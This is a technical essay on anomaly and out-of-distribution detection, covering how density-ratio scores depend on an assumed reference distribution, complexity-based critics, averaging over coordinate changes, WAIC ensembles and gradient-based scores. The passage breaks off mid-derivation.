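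Assuming that anomalies lie far from normal data, or that densities are smooth, also requires choosing a geometry in which the assumption holds. Fang and colleagues make this choice explicit in the case where P and Q fill the space evenly, by specifying the volume measure μ in their condition. After a change of coordinates, the condition describes the same pairs of P and Q if we carry μ along, but it can describe different pairs if we use ordinary volume in the new coordinates instead.

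## Stating the assumption as a reference distribution

A guess about anomalies can be stated as a reference distribution with density q, which stands in for the unknown out-distribution Q. The detector scores an input x by the density ratio p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of normal data, and flags inputs with a low ratio. When the coordinates change, the reference distribution can be transformed along with the data, as Fang and colleagues' volume measure is.

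### The best score for a named out-distribution

If we know Q, we can use its density as q, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule for flagging inputs. Suppose we allow a false positive rate of 5%. Flagging a small region adds its probability under P to the false positive rate and its probability under Q to the detection rate, so we should start with the regions where q/p is largest and stop when the false positive rate reaches 5%. No other rule with the same false positive rate catches more anomalies from Q. This is true at every false positive rate, so scoring inputs by q/p also gives the highest possible AUROC.

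The ratio does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor J(x) of an invertible map f cancels:

new p at f(x) ÷ new q at f(x) = [p(x) ÷ J(x)] ÷ [q(x) ÷ J(x)] = p(x) ÷ q(x)

Suppose stray darts are equally likely at every distance x from the centre of the dartboard. Then p is 2x and q is 1, so the ratio p/q is 2x and the rule flags darts near the centre. If we record x⁴ instead, p becomes 1/(2x²) and q becomes 1/(4x³), but their ratio is still 2x. The physicists' weakly supervised classifier kept its performance in all coordinates because its output also estimated a ratio of two densities.

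### The reference hidden in the low-density rule

Flagging low-density inputs assumes a reference distribution even when none is stated. Dividing by a constant q does not change how inputs rank, so Bishop's rule is a density-ratio rule with anomalies spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. (If the space is unbounded, we can take q to be uniform over a very large region.) Le Lan and Dinh trace this reading to Bishop's paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. They also point out that a density is by definition a ratio, because it compares the probability of a small region with its volume. Changing the coordinates changes the volumes, and therefore the reference.

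On the dartboard, flagging darts with low density after recording x^k amounts to assuming that stray darts have density kx^(k−1) at distance x. With k = 4, the assumed density is 4x³, so the rule flags darts near the rim. With k = 2, the assumed density is 2x, the same as that of normal darts. The ratio of the two densities is then 1 everywhere, so low density could not single out any dart in those coordinates.

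For photographs, a uniform distribution over pixel values produces coloured static. Encoding an image under this distribution takes 8 bits per dimension when each colour value has 256 levels. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed far fewer bits for both unseen photographs and house numbers. Over a whole image, the ratio therefore favours "normal" over static by about 13,900 bits for the photographs and 17,200 bits for the house numbers. Bishop's rule classifies the house numbers as normal because they are even less like static than the photographs are.

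Experiments by Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, fit this reading. They trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood to detect anomalies. All three models had an AUROC of 1.000 on images of random noise. On single-colour images, which are at the opposite extreme from noise, the AUROCs were 0.010, 0.042 and 0.299.

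### What researchers have used as the reference

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that background statistics can dominate the likelihood of models that predict an image pixel by pixel. They divided this likelihood by that of a background model, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a second model of the same kind trained on perturbed samples. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the score depends on the object. The method improved detection for images and genomic sequences. Dividing by the background model amounts to assuming that anomalies have a familiar background and scrambled content.

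Schirrmeister and colleagues used a model of images in general, trained on a collection such as 80 Million Tiny Images. Dividing by a general model removes the part of the score that Glow models share whatever their training data. A general collection may well include images like the normal ones, but with exact densities that does no harm. If the reference is a mixture of p, with weight λ, and the density r of everything else, then:

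p ÷ [λp + (1 − λ)r] = 1 ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(r ÷ p)]

The right-hand side increases with p/r, so both ratios rank inputs identically. The method therefore assumes that anomalies are other images, in roughly the same proportions as in the collection.

A file compressor can also serve as a reference. Suppose a lossless compressor turns x into a file of L(x) bits, and no file is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−L(x)) add up to at most 1 over all inputs, so they act as probabilities. Serrà and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed the score:

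−log₂ p(x) − L(x)

This is the logarithm of q/p, so a high score marks an anomaly. In an invented example, a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 6 as a compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 4. The scores are −2.5 and −1.6, so the house number is now more anomalous.

Serrà and colleagues chose this correction because simple images tend to receive high likelihoods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment in which they start from random noise and simplify it step by step by averaging neighbouring pixels. A compressor also assigns simple images a high probability, which offsets the high likelihood from the model. Using the compressor as the reference therefore assumes that anomalies are easy to compress.

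Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on normal data together with a large auxiliary collection of real images or texts that served as outliers. An ideal classifier trained to separate equal numbers of draws from P and from q outputs p/(p + q), which rises with p/q, so nobody has to estimate either density. Outlier exposure does not always recover this ratio. One version teaches a classifier to spread its confidence evenly over the classes whenever it receives an outlier.

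Hendrycks and colleagues reported that their detectors also caught kinds of anomaly missing from the auxiliary collection. The choice of outliers matters, since they also found that some characteristics of the collection improved detection. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) lists a method with outlier exposure as the state of the art at the time on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet anomaly benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues later trained PixelCNN++, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, to assign low probability to particular anomalous images, and its likelihoods for normal images stayed high.

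These recipes do not all preserve the invariance of the ratio. If we rewrite all the photographs in a new format, the auxiliary outliers change format along with the normal data, and the ideal ratio stays the same. But adding noise to the pixels is a different perturbation from adding noise to their logarithms, and a compressor built for pixels may do badly on any other format. Applying either of these recipes afresh in each set of coordinates gives a different q.

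Le Lan and Dinh call the reference "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed". Zhang and colleagues add that a ratio is optimal only if the guess is right, and gives up power against other out-distributions. Cai and Li's comparison shows how much results can vary. They tested the background-model ratio and the compressor score with PixelCNN++ and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image compactly and then reconstructs it. The normal data were CIFAR-10, and LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes. The table gives AUROCs:

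| Anomalies | PixelCNN++: low likelihood | PixelCNN++: background ratio | PixelCNN++: compressor | VAE: low likelihood | VAE: background ratio | VAE: compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.129 | 0.949 | 0.737 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.907 |
| MNIST digits | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.967 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.984 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.640 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.174 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
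| Single colour | 0.042 | 0.428 | 1.000 | 0.299 | 0.353 | 1.000 |
| Average of nine collections | 0.226 | 0.640 | 0.877 | 0.264 | 0.697 | 0.798 |

Both references raised the average but made some results worse. The background ratio detected house numbers but not digits with PixelCNN++, and the reverse with the VAE. Since the method was the same, part of the failure must come from how the models estimated the densities, so the table cannot isolate the effect of a wrong guess.

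A reference can also be unnecessary. When Cai and Li trained the VAE on larger images of celebrity faces and tested it on photographs of nature, places and textures, low likelihood alone averaged 0.952. The compressor score did no better, and the background ratio averaged 0.898.

### What a wrong reference costs

Suppose normal data are sequences of 20 tosses of a fair coin. We know this distribution exactly, so there is no estimation error, and because the data are discrete, the probabilities don't depend on a choice of coordinates. Every sequence has the same probability, about one in a million, so we can't single out any of them by low probability or typicality.

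Now suppose we expect a faulty coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The ratio p/q falls as the number of heads grows, so the best rule flags sequences with many heads. The table compares it with two alternatives:

| Rule | Fair coin (false positives) | 90% heads | 90% tails | Strict alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 15 or more heads | 2.1% | 98.9% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Flag 16 or more heads, or 4 or fewer | 1.2% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 0% |
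| The same, plus the two alternating sequences | 1.2% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 100% |

If the fault favours tails, the first rule catches almost no faulty sequences, while flagging sequences at random would catch 2.1% of them. Preparing for both biases reduces power against the expected bias by about three percentage points. Adding the alternating sequences reduces it very little, because a fair coin produces one of them only about twice in a million runs.

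Each of the million sequences is the fixed output of some conceivable faulty device, so if we kept adding patterns until the rule covered every such device, it would flag every sequence. We need a way to decide which patterns should get a share of the false positives. Alternation seems a better candidate than an arbitrary string of heads and tails because we can describe it in two words.

### Simplicity as a universal reference

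Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, develops this idea into a score for any kind of digital data:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A high value of U marks x as an anomaly. Information theorists call U the randomness deficiency, and Theis calls it a universal critic.

For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, −log₂ P(x) is 1,000 for every sequence. A program that prints 1,000 heads might be 50 bits long, which gives a deficiency of 950. Most sequences have no description much shorter than a list of the tosses, so their deficiency is around zero or below.

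The score limits the false positive rate. Like the compressor's file lengths, the lengths of the shortest programs define a reference, 2^(−K(x)), whose values add up to at most 1. The average of 2^U under P is therefore also at most 1, so a normal input has a probability of at most 2^(−k) of scoring k bits or more. A threshold of 4.33 bits keeps the false positive rate below 5% for any P.

Theis's main argument for the score starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If an input can be anomalous in several ways, with out-distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, a natural reference is their mixture, weighted by prior probabilities πₙ. Suppose only that some computer program could simulate the process behind an anomaly. Programs are strings of bits, so we can number them, and the reference becomes a mixture S of all computable distributions. With suitable weights, −log₂ S(x) differs from K(x) by a bounded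 amount.

The mixture also limits the loss from not knowing Q. S(x) is at least π_Q × Q(x), where π_Q is the weight of the true out-distribution, so:

log₂ [S(x) ÷ P(x)] ≥ log₂ [Q(x) ÷ P(x)] − log₂ (1 ÷ π_Q)

The universal score therefore falls short of the best score for Q by at most log₂(1/π_Q) bits, roughly the length of a description of Q. For a mixture of only the three coin faults with equal weights, the loss is at most 1.6 bits. This loss occurs only once per batch of inputs, while the evidence against P grows with every input.

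This is consistent with the theorem that no single-input test has guaranteed power against every Q. When P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q covers only the lower half, a reading from Q gives one bit of evidence against P, but specifying which half Q covers takes one bit, so the net evidence is zero. Likewise, a device that always outputs one arbitrary sequence of 20 tosses gives 20 bits of evidence but takes about 20 bits to describe, so the two roughly cancel.

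Larger batches help, but not equally for every anomaly. In the example of a density with k waves, each reading gives 0.44 bits of evidence on average, however fine the waves are. Specifying a typical k near one million takes at least 20 bits, so the guarantee is vacuous until there are more than 45 readings, and finer waves need more.

The frozen camera is a more favourable case. Suppose a normal frame has a probability of 2^(−10,000) and its shortest program takes about 10,000 bits. A single frame then has a deficiency near zero. If P treats frames as independent, a pair has a code length of 20,000 bits under P, but a program of little more than 10,000 bits can print the same frame twice. The repeated pair therefore has a deficiency of nearly 10,000 bits.

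Theis also considers a source that has memorised a large set of genuine photographs and outputs one at random. A single output passes, because describing the source would require listing every photograph. He thinks this is correct, since nobody could tell such an output from a new photograph either.

*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) shows how far this blind spot extends. The paper studies lossy compression in which restored images should look realistic, and defines a critic as any score δ for which the average of 2^δ under P is at most 1. Every critic is then the log-ratio of some reference to P, and every suitable lossless compressor yields a critic. One example checks the longest run of heads, which should be close to 10 in 1,000 fair tosses but is too short when people invent "random" sequences. A universal critic's score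 falls below that of any critic a program can approximate from below by at most a constant, which depends on that critic but not on the input.

They then draw a long list of sequences from P once and pick every later output from it. The resulting source can differ greatly from P, since most sequences are not on the list. But averaged over the possible lists, any critic's positive score for a batch of outputs is at most one bit, plus a correction for picking the same sequence twice. With 2¹⁰⁰ sequences on the list and a batch of one million, the chance of a repeat is below 10⁻¹⁸.

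Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) write in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* that, unless the batch size grows exponentially with sequence length, a compression system can satisfy all these critics without any randomness. With large enough batches, the critics in effect compare the two distributions in full. In anomaly detection, a complicated enough out-distribution can therefore be far from P and still go undetected by the universal critic for any practical number of inputs.

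### How much the universal reference assumes

The mixture S includes every computable out-distribution but gives more weight to simple ones. Using the score therefore means assuming that anomalies come from processes that have short descriptions compared with the evidence they leave. This assumption is plausible for stuck sensors and frozen cameras.

The case is much less clear for a photograph of a fox when the normal data are cats and dogs. A model trained on cats and dogs may encode the fox in few bits, because its training data also contain fur, grass and daylight. The shortest program that outputs the photograph can't use the training data, so it may well be longer than the model's encoding. The deficiency is then negative, and the limit on false alarms gives no reason to flag the photograph. A threshold calibrated on normal photographs could still flag it, but only if most of them have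 even lower deficiencies.

Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant is negligible for very long inputs or large batches. For 20 coin tosses it can determine the result, because the deficiency cannot exceed 20 bits and a translator is likely to be far longer. We can also design a language in which a one-word command prints a chosen photograph, which makes that photograph one of the simplest inputs in that language.

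Changes of representation have a similarly limited effect. Renaming discrete inputs doesn't change their probabilities, and it changes K by at most about the length of a program for the renaming. Replacing jet masses with their logarithms takes a very short program, so it should hardly alter the scores. A map designed to swap particular inputs may need a long program, so it could alter them more. How much a change of coordinates can matter therefore depends on how easy the map is to program, which again varies with the language.

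No program can compute K for every input. Hamdi and colleagues can set this aside because they only need to prove that a compression system would satisfy the critic, but anomaly detection requires running the critic. Theis accepts that universal critics are not immediately practical and proposes them as a guide for designing and analysing practical scores.

He considers Serrà and colleagues' compressor score one such approximation, and takes its success at detecting outliers as support for his definition. A compressed file plus the program that unpacks it is itself a program for x, so its length is an upper bound on K. A compressor can therefore underestimate the deficiency, but it can overestimate it by no more than the constant length of the unpacking program. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of π, but an ordinary compressor shortens them no more than it would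 random digits.

A compressor's design determines which patterns it misses. PNG, the image format that Cai and Li used, predicts each pixel from its neighbours and shortens repeated strings, so it best compresses flat and repetitive images, such as digits on a plain background or images of a single colour. Photographs of scenes have large PNG files, which lower their anomaly scores. With Glow, the AUROC for LSUN scenes fell from 0.890 using low likelihood to 0.213 using the compressor score. Cai and Li's own method keeps PNG as the reference but gives the model an extra copy of each image that emphasises edges and fine detail. It raised Glow's average AUROC over the nine collections from 0.727 to 0.802 but lowered the AUROC for the scenes further, to 0.114.

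## Averaging over representations and over models

Someone who cannot justify any single set of coordinates could average the results from many. Le Lan and Dinh ended the discussion in the first version of their paper, from 2020, with a one-sentence suggestion to put a prior probability on the possible reparametrizations and average over them. The version published in 2021 leaves this out, and nobody appears to have built an anomaly detector this way since.

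The precedent cited for this suggestion is *Reparametrization Invariance for non-parametric Causal Discovery*, in which Jørgensen and Hauberg (2020) used random coordinates to decide which of two variables causes the other.

### Random coordinates for causal direction

Suppose we know the horsepower and acceleration of many cars and want to work out from these numbers alone which one affects the other. Jørgensen and Hauberg start from the principle that applying an invertible map to either variable does not change the causal direction. For example, if horsepower affects acceleration, so does the logarithm of horsepower.

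Their method compares how well each variable predicts the other. To test whether X predicts Y, they sort the N pairs by X, scale Y to have a variance of 1, and measure how much Y jumps from one pair to the next:

C(X→Y) = 1 − [sum of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²] ÷ [2(N − 1)]

With enough data, this approaches the share of Y's variance that X explains. They conclude that X causes Y if C(X→Y) is larger than C(Y→X). A change of scale can reverse this comparison, so they repeat it in many random coordinates. To make a random increasing map, they draw a smooth random curve from a Gaussian process, subtract its minimum to make it nonnegative, and integrate it. They generate 100 random reparametrizations for each pair of variables, resample the data 300 times under each, and estimate how often each of the two values is larger.

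The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on four kinds of simulated data:

| Simulated data | Original coordinates only | Averaged over random maps |
|---|---|---|
| General | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Low noise | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| Gaussian cause and Gaussian noise | 73.5 | 61.5 |

On 103 pairs of real variables, most runs with random maps were right 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 58% to 61% for most runs without them.

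Averaging reduced performance by 12 percentage points on the Gaussian data. Jørgensen and Hauberg conjecture that the method without random maps is biased towards choosing a Gaussian variable as the cause, which happened to be right for these data. The original coordinates contained a useful clue that averaging removed. TransferLab raises the same objection to invariance in anomaly detection with its story about the unlucky measurement.

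The paper also shows that an invariant method can give correct answers without a sound basis. Jørgensen and Hauberg tested a deliberately simplistic rule that counts the distinct values of each variable and picks the variable with fewer as the cause. The rule is invariant because invertible maps don't change these counts. It was right on about 57% to 61% of the real pairs and agreed with an established method on 98 of the 103, which led them to suspect that the established method succeeded because of duplicated values in the data.

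They found that the choice of distribution over maps made little difference as long as the maps were diverse. For density scores, that choice can reverse the result.

### The reference distribution hidden in the average

Neither paper works out what averaging would do to a density score, but we can derive it from the change-of-variables formula. Let J_f(x) be the factor by which a map f stretches the space around x. The log-density in the new coordinates is log p(x) − log J_f(x). Averaging over the prior on maps gives:

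averaged score = log p(x) − mean of log J_f(x) = log [p(x) ÷ r(x)]

Here r(x) is the geometric mean of the stretching factors at x. The averaged score is therefore a density ratio with r as the reference distribution (after rescaling, if its integral is finite). Because the prior over maps determines r, choosing a prior is an indirect guess about where anomalies fall.

The prior affects the score only through r. If r is positive and continuous, a single map can stretch the space around each point x by a factor of r(x). On a line, that map is the integral of r. Ranking inputs by low density in the map's coordinates gives the same order as the averaged score, so averaging over many coordinate systems is equivalent to choosing this one.

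For the darts, recording z = x^k gives a log-density of (2 − k) log x plus a constant. The average over a prior on k is:

averaged score = (2 − mean k) × log x + constant

If the mean of k is below 2, the rule flags darts near the centre. If it is above 2, the rule flags darts near the rim. If it is exactly 2, the rule gives every dart the same score. A prior with a mean of 2.5 gives the same ranking as recording x^2.5.

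The result also depends on what we average. Suppose the prior puts 60% on recording the distance and 40% on recording its fourth power, so the mean of k is 2.2. We could average the log-densities, the densities themselves, or each dart's rank, meaning the share of normal darts with a lower density. The three choices flag different darts:

| Quantity averaged | Darts flagged at a 5% false positive rate |
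|---|---|
| Log-density | x above 0.975 |
| Density | x between 0.676 and 0.712 |
| Rank | x below 0.224 |

Most of the prior weight favours the distance, so averaging ranks does too. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to Jørgensen and Hauberg's, which counts how often each direction wins. Averaging densities flags a ring of darts that neither coordinate system would flag alone.

### Why no prior over maps is neutral

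A prior that favoured no coordinates would give the same answer to two people who recorded the same darts differently. A prior on powers does not do this. Suppose both people use a prior with a mean power of 1.5. The person who recorded the distance flags the centre, but the person who recorded the square of the distance is averaging over powers of the distance with a mean of 3, and so flags the rim.

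They could agree by transforming the prior along with the data, as they would a reference distribution. But then they need to know the prior's original coordinates.

The same prior can work from every starting point only if its distribution over maps f stays the same when we apply any fixed map g before f. No probability distribution over all smooth invertible maps can satisfy this. Some maps g keep a point x₀ in place but double the volume around it. Applying such a g first adds log 2 to log J_f(x₀) for every f, so the distribution of log J_f(x₀) would have to stay the same after a shift of log 2. If we cut the number line into intervals of length log 2, they would all have the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

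Truncating the range gives a proper prior, but the result then depends on the cut-off. Suppose we make log k uniform between two limits, which treats k = 1/2 and k = 2 alike. If k ranges from 1/5 to 5, its mean is 1.49 and the rule flags the centre, but if k ranges from 1/10 to 10, its mean is 2.15 and the rule flags the rim.

The random maps in the causal experiments also favour particular coordinates. A Gaussian process of the kind Jørgensen and Hauberg use behaves the same way throughout the range, except near the ends. If the range is long compared with the waves in the random curve, the average log-stretching is about the same throughout the middle. The implied reference is then nearly uniform there, so the averaged score ranks those inputs much as low density does in the original coordinates.

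Neutral priors do exist for smaller groups of maps. If we turn a dartboard by 30 degrees and then by a uniformly random angle, the total angle is still uniformly random. Rotations form a compact group, which roughly means that its members cannot grow without bound as the powers can. Every compact group has an invariant probability distribution. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) notes that averaging a function uniformly over the transformed versions of an input makes it exactly invariant.

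On the dartboard, this makes a score independent of direction, which satisfies Tan's weaker symmetry requirement, but it does not help us choose between the distance and its fourth power.

### Averaging over trained models

We can also average over models in one fixed set of coordinates. Networks that start from different random weights learn somewhat different densities from the same data. Choi and colleagues trained five models independently on each full training set and combined their log-densities into one score:

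WAIC(x) = mean of log p_θ(x) − variance of log p_θ(x)

The mean and variance are over the models, and θ stands for a model's weights. A low score marks an anomaly. Subtracting the variance lowers the score of inputs whose density depends heavily on which model we happened to train. The score is named after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which corrects for the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data.

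The results surprised Choi and colleagues. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.075 with a single model to 1.00 with WAIC, and the AUROC for celebrity faces rose from 0.756 to 0.997. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs flipped upside down stayed at about 0.5.

They had expected WAIC to fail. When they fitted an ensemble of normal distributions to draws from a normal distribution, WAIC was highest at the origin and fell steadily with distance, just as the density does. It should therefore accept inputs that lie closer to the origin than the shell where most draws fall, and Glow places house numbers there in its latent space. WAIC nevertheless did better than a baseline that measured distance from the shell, whose AUROC was 0.744. The five models placed house numbers and faces at more variable distances from the origin than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the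 variance term distinguished them.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this. Nalisnick and colleagues trained their own five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and found that the WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 photographs or were higher. They tested two differences in training, the optimisation algorithm and the use of early stopping, and neither explained the discrepancy. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also used ensembles of five, but of VAEs. In all three of their tests, WAIC did worse than plain likelihood:

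| Normal data | Anomalies | Plain likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 0.557 | 0.541 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| Eight classes of Fashion-MNIST | The other two classes | 0.565 | 0.446 |

Choi and colleagues had reported 0.423 for plain likelihood and 0.766 for WAIC on the pair in the top row, also with VAEs.

In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues tested WAIC with flow matching, a newer way of training flows, and it again performed poorly. The variance across their models was about as high for CIFAR-10 photographs as for house numbers. They suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow, which would reduce the variance across models. That may be true, but it can't explain why WAIC failed with Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow models.

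*Resultant* (2024) argues that WAIC should improve on the likelihood of a single model if the ensemble is large enough. This relies on the intuition that unfamiliar data get a large variance, but Bomatter and colleagues did not find this. Whether an ensemble's estimates vary more for anomalies seems to depend on the models and on details of their training that nobody has fully identified.

### Which part of WAIC depends on the coordinates

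A change of coordinates subtracts log J(x) from the log-density of x under every model. Since the models all shift by the same amount, their variance stays the same. Their mean shifts with them, so WAIC as a whole depends on the coordinates in the same way as the log-density of a single model. (The logarithm is essential here. *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (2022) writes WAIC with likelihoods instead of their logarithms, and in that form the variance would change too, because every likelihood is divided by J(x).)

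The shift can be large for ordinary images. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) converted CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. For the first 20 photographs, the change in log-density ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. This 1.58 spread exceeds the average gap of about 1.08 between unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers in the original Glow experiment. Changing the colour format could therefore change which images a likelihood score flags.

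### Scoring by disagreement alone

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato drop the mean and keep only the disagreement. They use a Bayesian VAE, in which a probability distribution over the weights, the posterior, replaces a single set of trained weights. The posterior gives more probability to weights that explain the training data well. They draw M sets of weights from an approximation to it and compute the likelihood of an input under each. They then divide each likelihood by the sum of all M, which gives shares w₁ to w_M that add up to 1. The score is:

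D(x) = 1 ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_M²)

D equals M if all the models give the input the same likelihood, and falls to 1 if one model's likelihood is far larger than the rest. With five models, if one gives the input ten times the likelihood each of the others gives it, D is about 1.9. A low D marks the input as an anomaly. A change of coordinates divides all M likelihoods by the same J(x), which cancels in the shares, so D does not change.

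With random draws of both the encoder's and the decoder's weights, the AUROCs on the three pairs in the table were 0.921, 0.814 and 0.683. These clearly improve on plain likelihood, although the VAEs were simple and their baseline scores were close to chance.

The score replaces a guess about where anomalies fall with the assumption that models trained on the same data agree about normal inputs and disagree about anomalies. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato point out that perfect density models would agree about anomalies too, since all of them would assign them low likelihood. Disagreement therefore helps detect anomalies only while the models are still uncertain.

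They interpret D as a measure of how much the model would learn from seeing the input. An input that only a few sampled models explain well would shift the posterior towards those models. In the published version of their paper, Le Lan and Dinh mention a similar idea from reinforcement learning, where some exploration methods use an approximate measure of information gain that is invariant to reparametrization.

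### Scoring by the size of the gradient

A related approach uses one trained model and measures how much training on an input would change its weights. In linear regression, adding an outlier can move the fitted line far more than adding a typical point. For a neural network, the size of the gradient of log p_θ(x) with respect to the weights measures this effect. Dauncey and colleagues expect it to be larger for anomalies, because training has already reduced it for normal data.

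They prove that the gradient with respect to the weights does not depend on how we represent the data. The proof again uses the term log J(x), which disappears when we differentiate because it depends on the input but not the weights.

To measure the size of the gradient g(x), statisticians use the Fisher information matrix F, which is the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over inputs drawn from the model:

s(x) = g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x)

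Multiplying by F⁻¹ stops weights with typically large gradients from dominating the total. For a Glow model with 44 million weights, storing F would take about 7,700 terabytes. Dauncey and colleagues therefore compute the logarithm of the gradient's squared length for each layer. They fit a Gaussian to each layer's values on held-out normal images and flag inputs with a low joint density. This last step applies Bishop's rule with the log gradient sizes as the coordinates.

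The table compares the AUROCs of this method and a typicality test for single images, using Glow:

| Training data | Anomalies | Typicality | Layer-wise gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | House numbers | 0.347 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.368 | 0.516 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 0.892 | 0.801 |
| ImageNet | Celebrity faces | 0.286 | 0.300 |

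The gradient method did better on most pairs with Glow, but neither method was consistently better with diffusion models. When the training data were varied photographs, the gradient method sometimes did worse than chance. Dauncey and colleagues question whether we should expect such a model to reject other photographs, because they see no meaningful boundary between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also limit the task from the start to anomalies that differ in meaning from the training data, citing Zhang and colleagues' proof that no single-input test works against every out-distribution.

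### The choice of models as the assumption

Disagreement and gradient scores are invariant and can still separate two points inside the support of P, because they use a family of models as well as P. The family consists of all the densities that the network could represent with different weights. In two or more dimensions, an invariant rule that uses only P cannot separate two such points.

Disagreement and gradient size are closely related. With N training examples and a well-behaved model, the posterior is approximately a normal distribution whose covariance is F⁻¹/N. A first-order approximation then gives:

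variance of log p_θ(x) ≈ s(x) ÷ N

More data makes the models' predictions differ less everywhere, but in this approximation it doesn't change how inputs rank by the size of that difference. The family of models and P determine the ranking.

In the sensor example, suppose normal readings follow a standard normal distribution and we fit a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. The gradients then give s(x) = (x⁴ + 1)/2. This score increases with distance from zero, from 0.5 at x = 0 to 41 at x = 3, so at a 5% false positive rate it flags readings beyond ±1.96. As before, that rule catches most readings from the sensor that shifts upwards but misses those from the sensor stuck near zero.

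The model can also include a parameter for the share of readings that come from a narrow peak at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This share is zero in the normal data, so the best-fitting density does not change. But the likelihood of a reading of exactly zero is very sensitive to the new parameter, so that reading's score rises from 0.5 to about 70, while the score at x = 3 stays at about 41. At the same false positive rate, the rule now flags readings beyond about ±2.18 and readings within about 0.026 of zero, and it catches roughly 80% of the readings from each fault.

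P and the fitted density are the same in both versions. Only the list of alternatives the model could have represented differs, and that list came from someone who knew how the sensor might fail. In a neural network, the architecture determines the alternatives, even though nobody writes them down.

The invariance holds if we translate the trained models into the new coordinates along with the data. If we instead train a standard image network from scratch on the logarithms of pixel values, we get a different family of models, and the scores can change. Dauncey and colleagues warn that invariance does not remove a network's built-in assumptions, which often encode distances between inputs.

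A similar problem arises with the weights. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second weight. Doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the network's function unchanged, but common approximations to the posterior can give the two settings different probabilities. The members of an ensemble drawn from such an approximation can therefore disagree more or less about an input depending on which of the equivalent settings training reached.

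The full Fisher score avoids this when F is invertible, because rescaling the weights changes g and F in ways that cancel. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the layer-wise score either, but rescaling individual weights within a layer can.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that invariance can be restored in general by stating explicitly how to measure distances between weight settings and converting that measure whenever the coordinates change. The most probable weights, for example, then stay the same in all coordinates. This works for any choice of distance, so requiring invariance does not determine which one to use.

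## How the choice of features decides which differences count

Most detectors for photographs score the features of a network trained for another task, usually classification. They measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, or how uncertain the network's classification of the image is. A feature extractor, unlike an invertible change of coordinates, discards information, so two images with the same features get the same score, however different they look. The extractor also enlarges the differences that were useful for its original task.

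Choi and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel of each image. If that pixel were dark in every cat photograph and bright in every dog photograph, the classifier would label a house number or an image of static with full confidence whenever its first pixel had a familiar brightness. No score computed from that pixel alone could detect that these images were unusual, and the classifier's perfect accuracy on normal data would not reveal the problem.

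They use the example to argue for modelling the density of the whole input. This discards nothing, but it also counts differences nobody cares about. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, points out that a minor variation in the background can make a photograph rare in pixel space without making it interesting.

### Why adding features has a cost

Someone who doesn't know which differences will matter could keep as many features as possible. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) prove in *No Free Lunch* that adding features makes a density-based detector less sensitive to each one. This result holds even if we know P exactly, so it is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory.

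In their model, a normal input has d independent attributes, each following a standard normal distribution. An anomaly differs only in one attribute, which is shifted by Δ standard deviations. Bishop's low-density rule then flags inputs whose squared distance from the centre is too large. For normal inputs, this squared distance has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The shift adds Δ² to the average, however many attributes there are. For large d, the result is:

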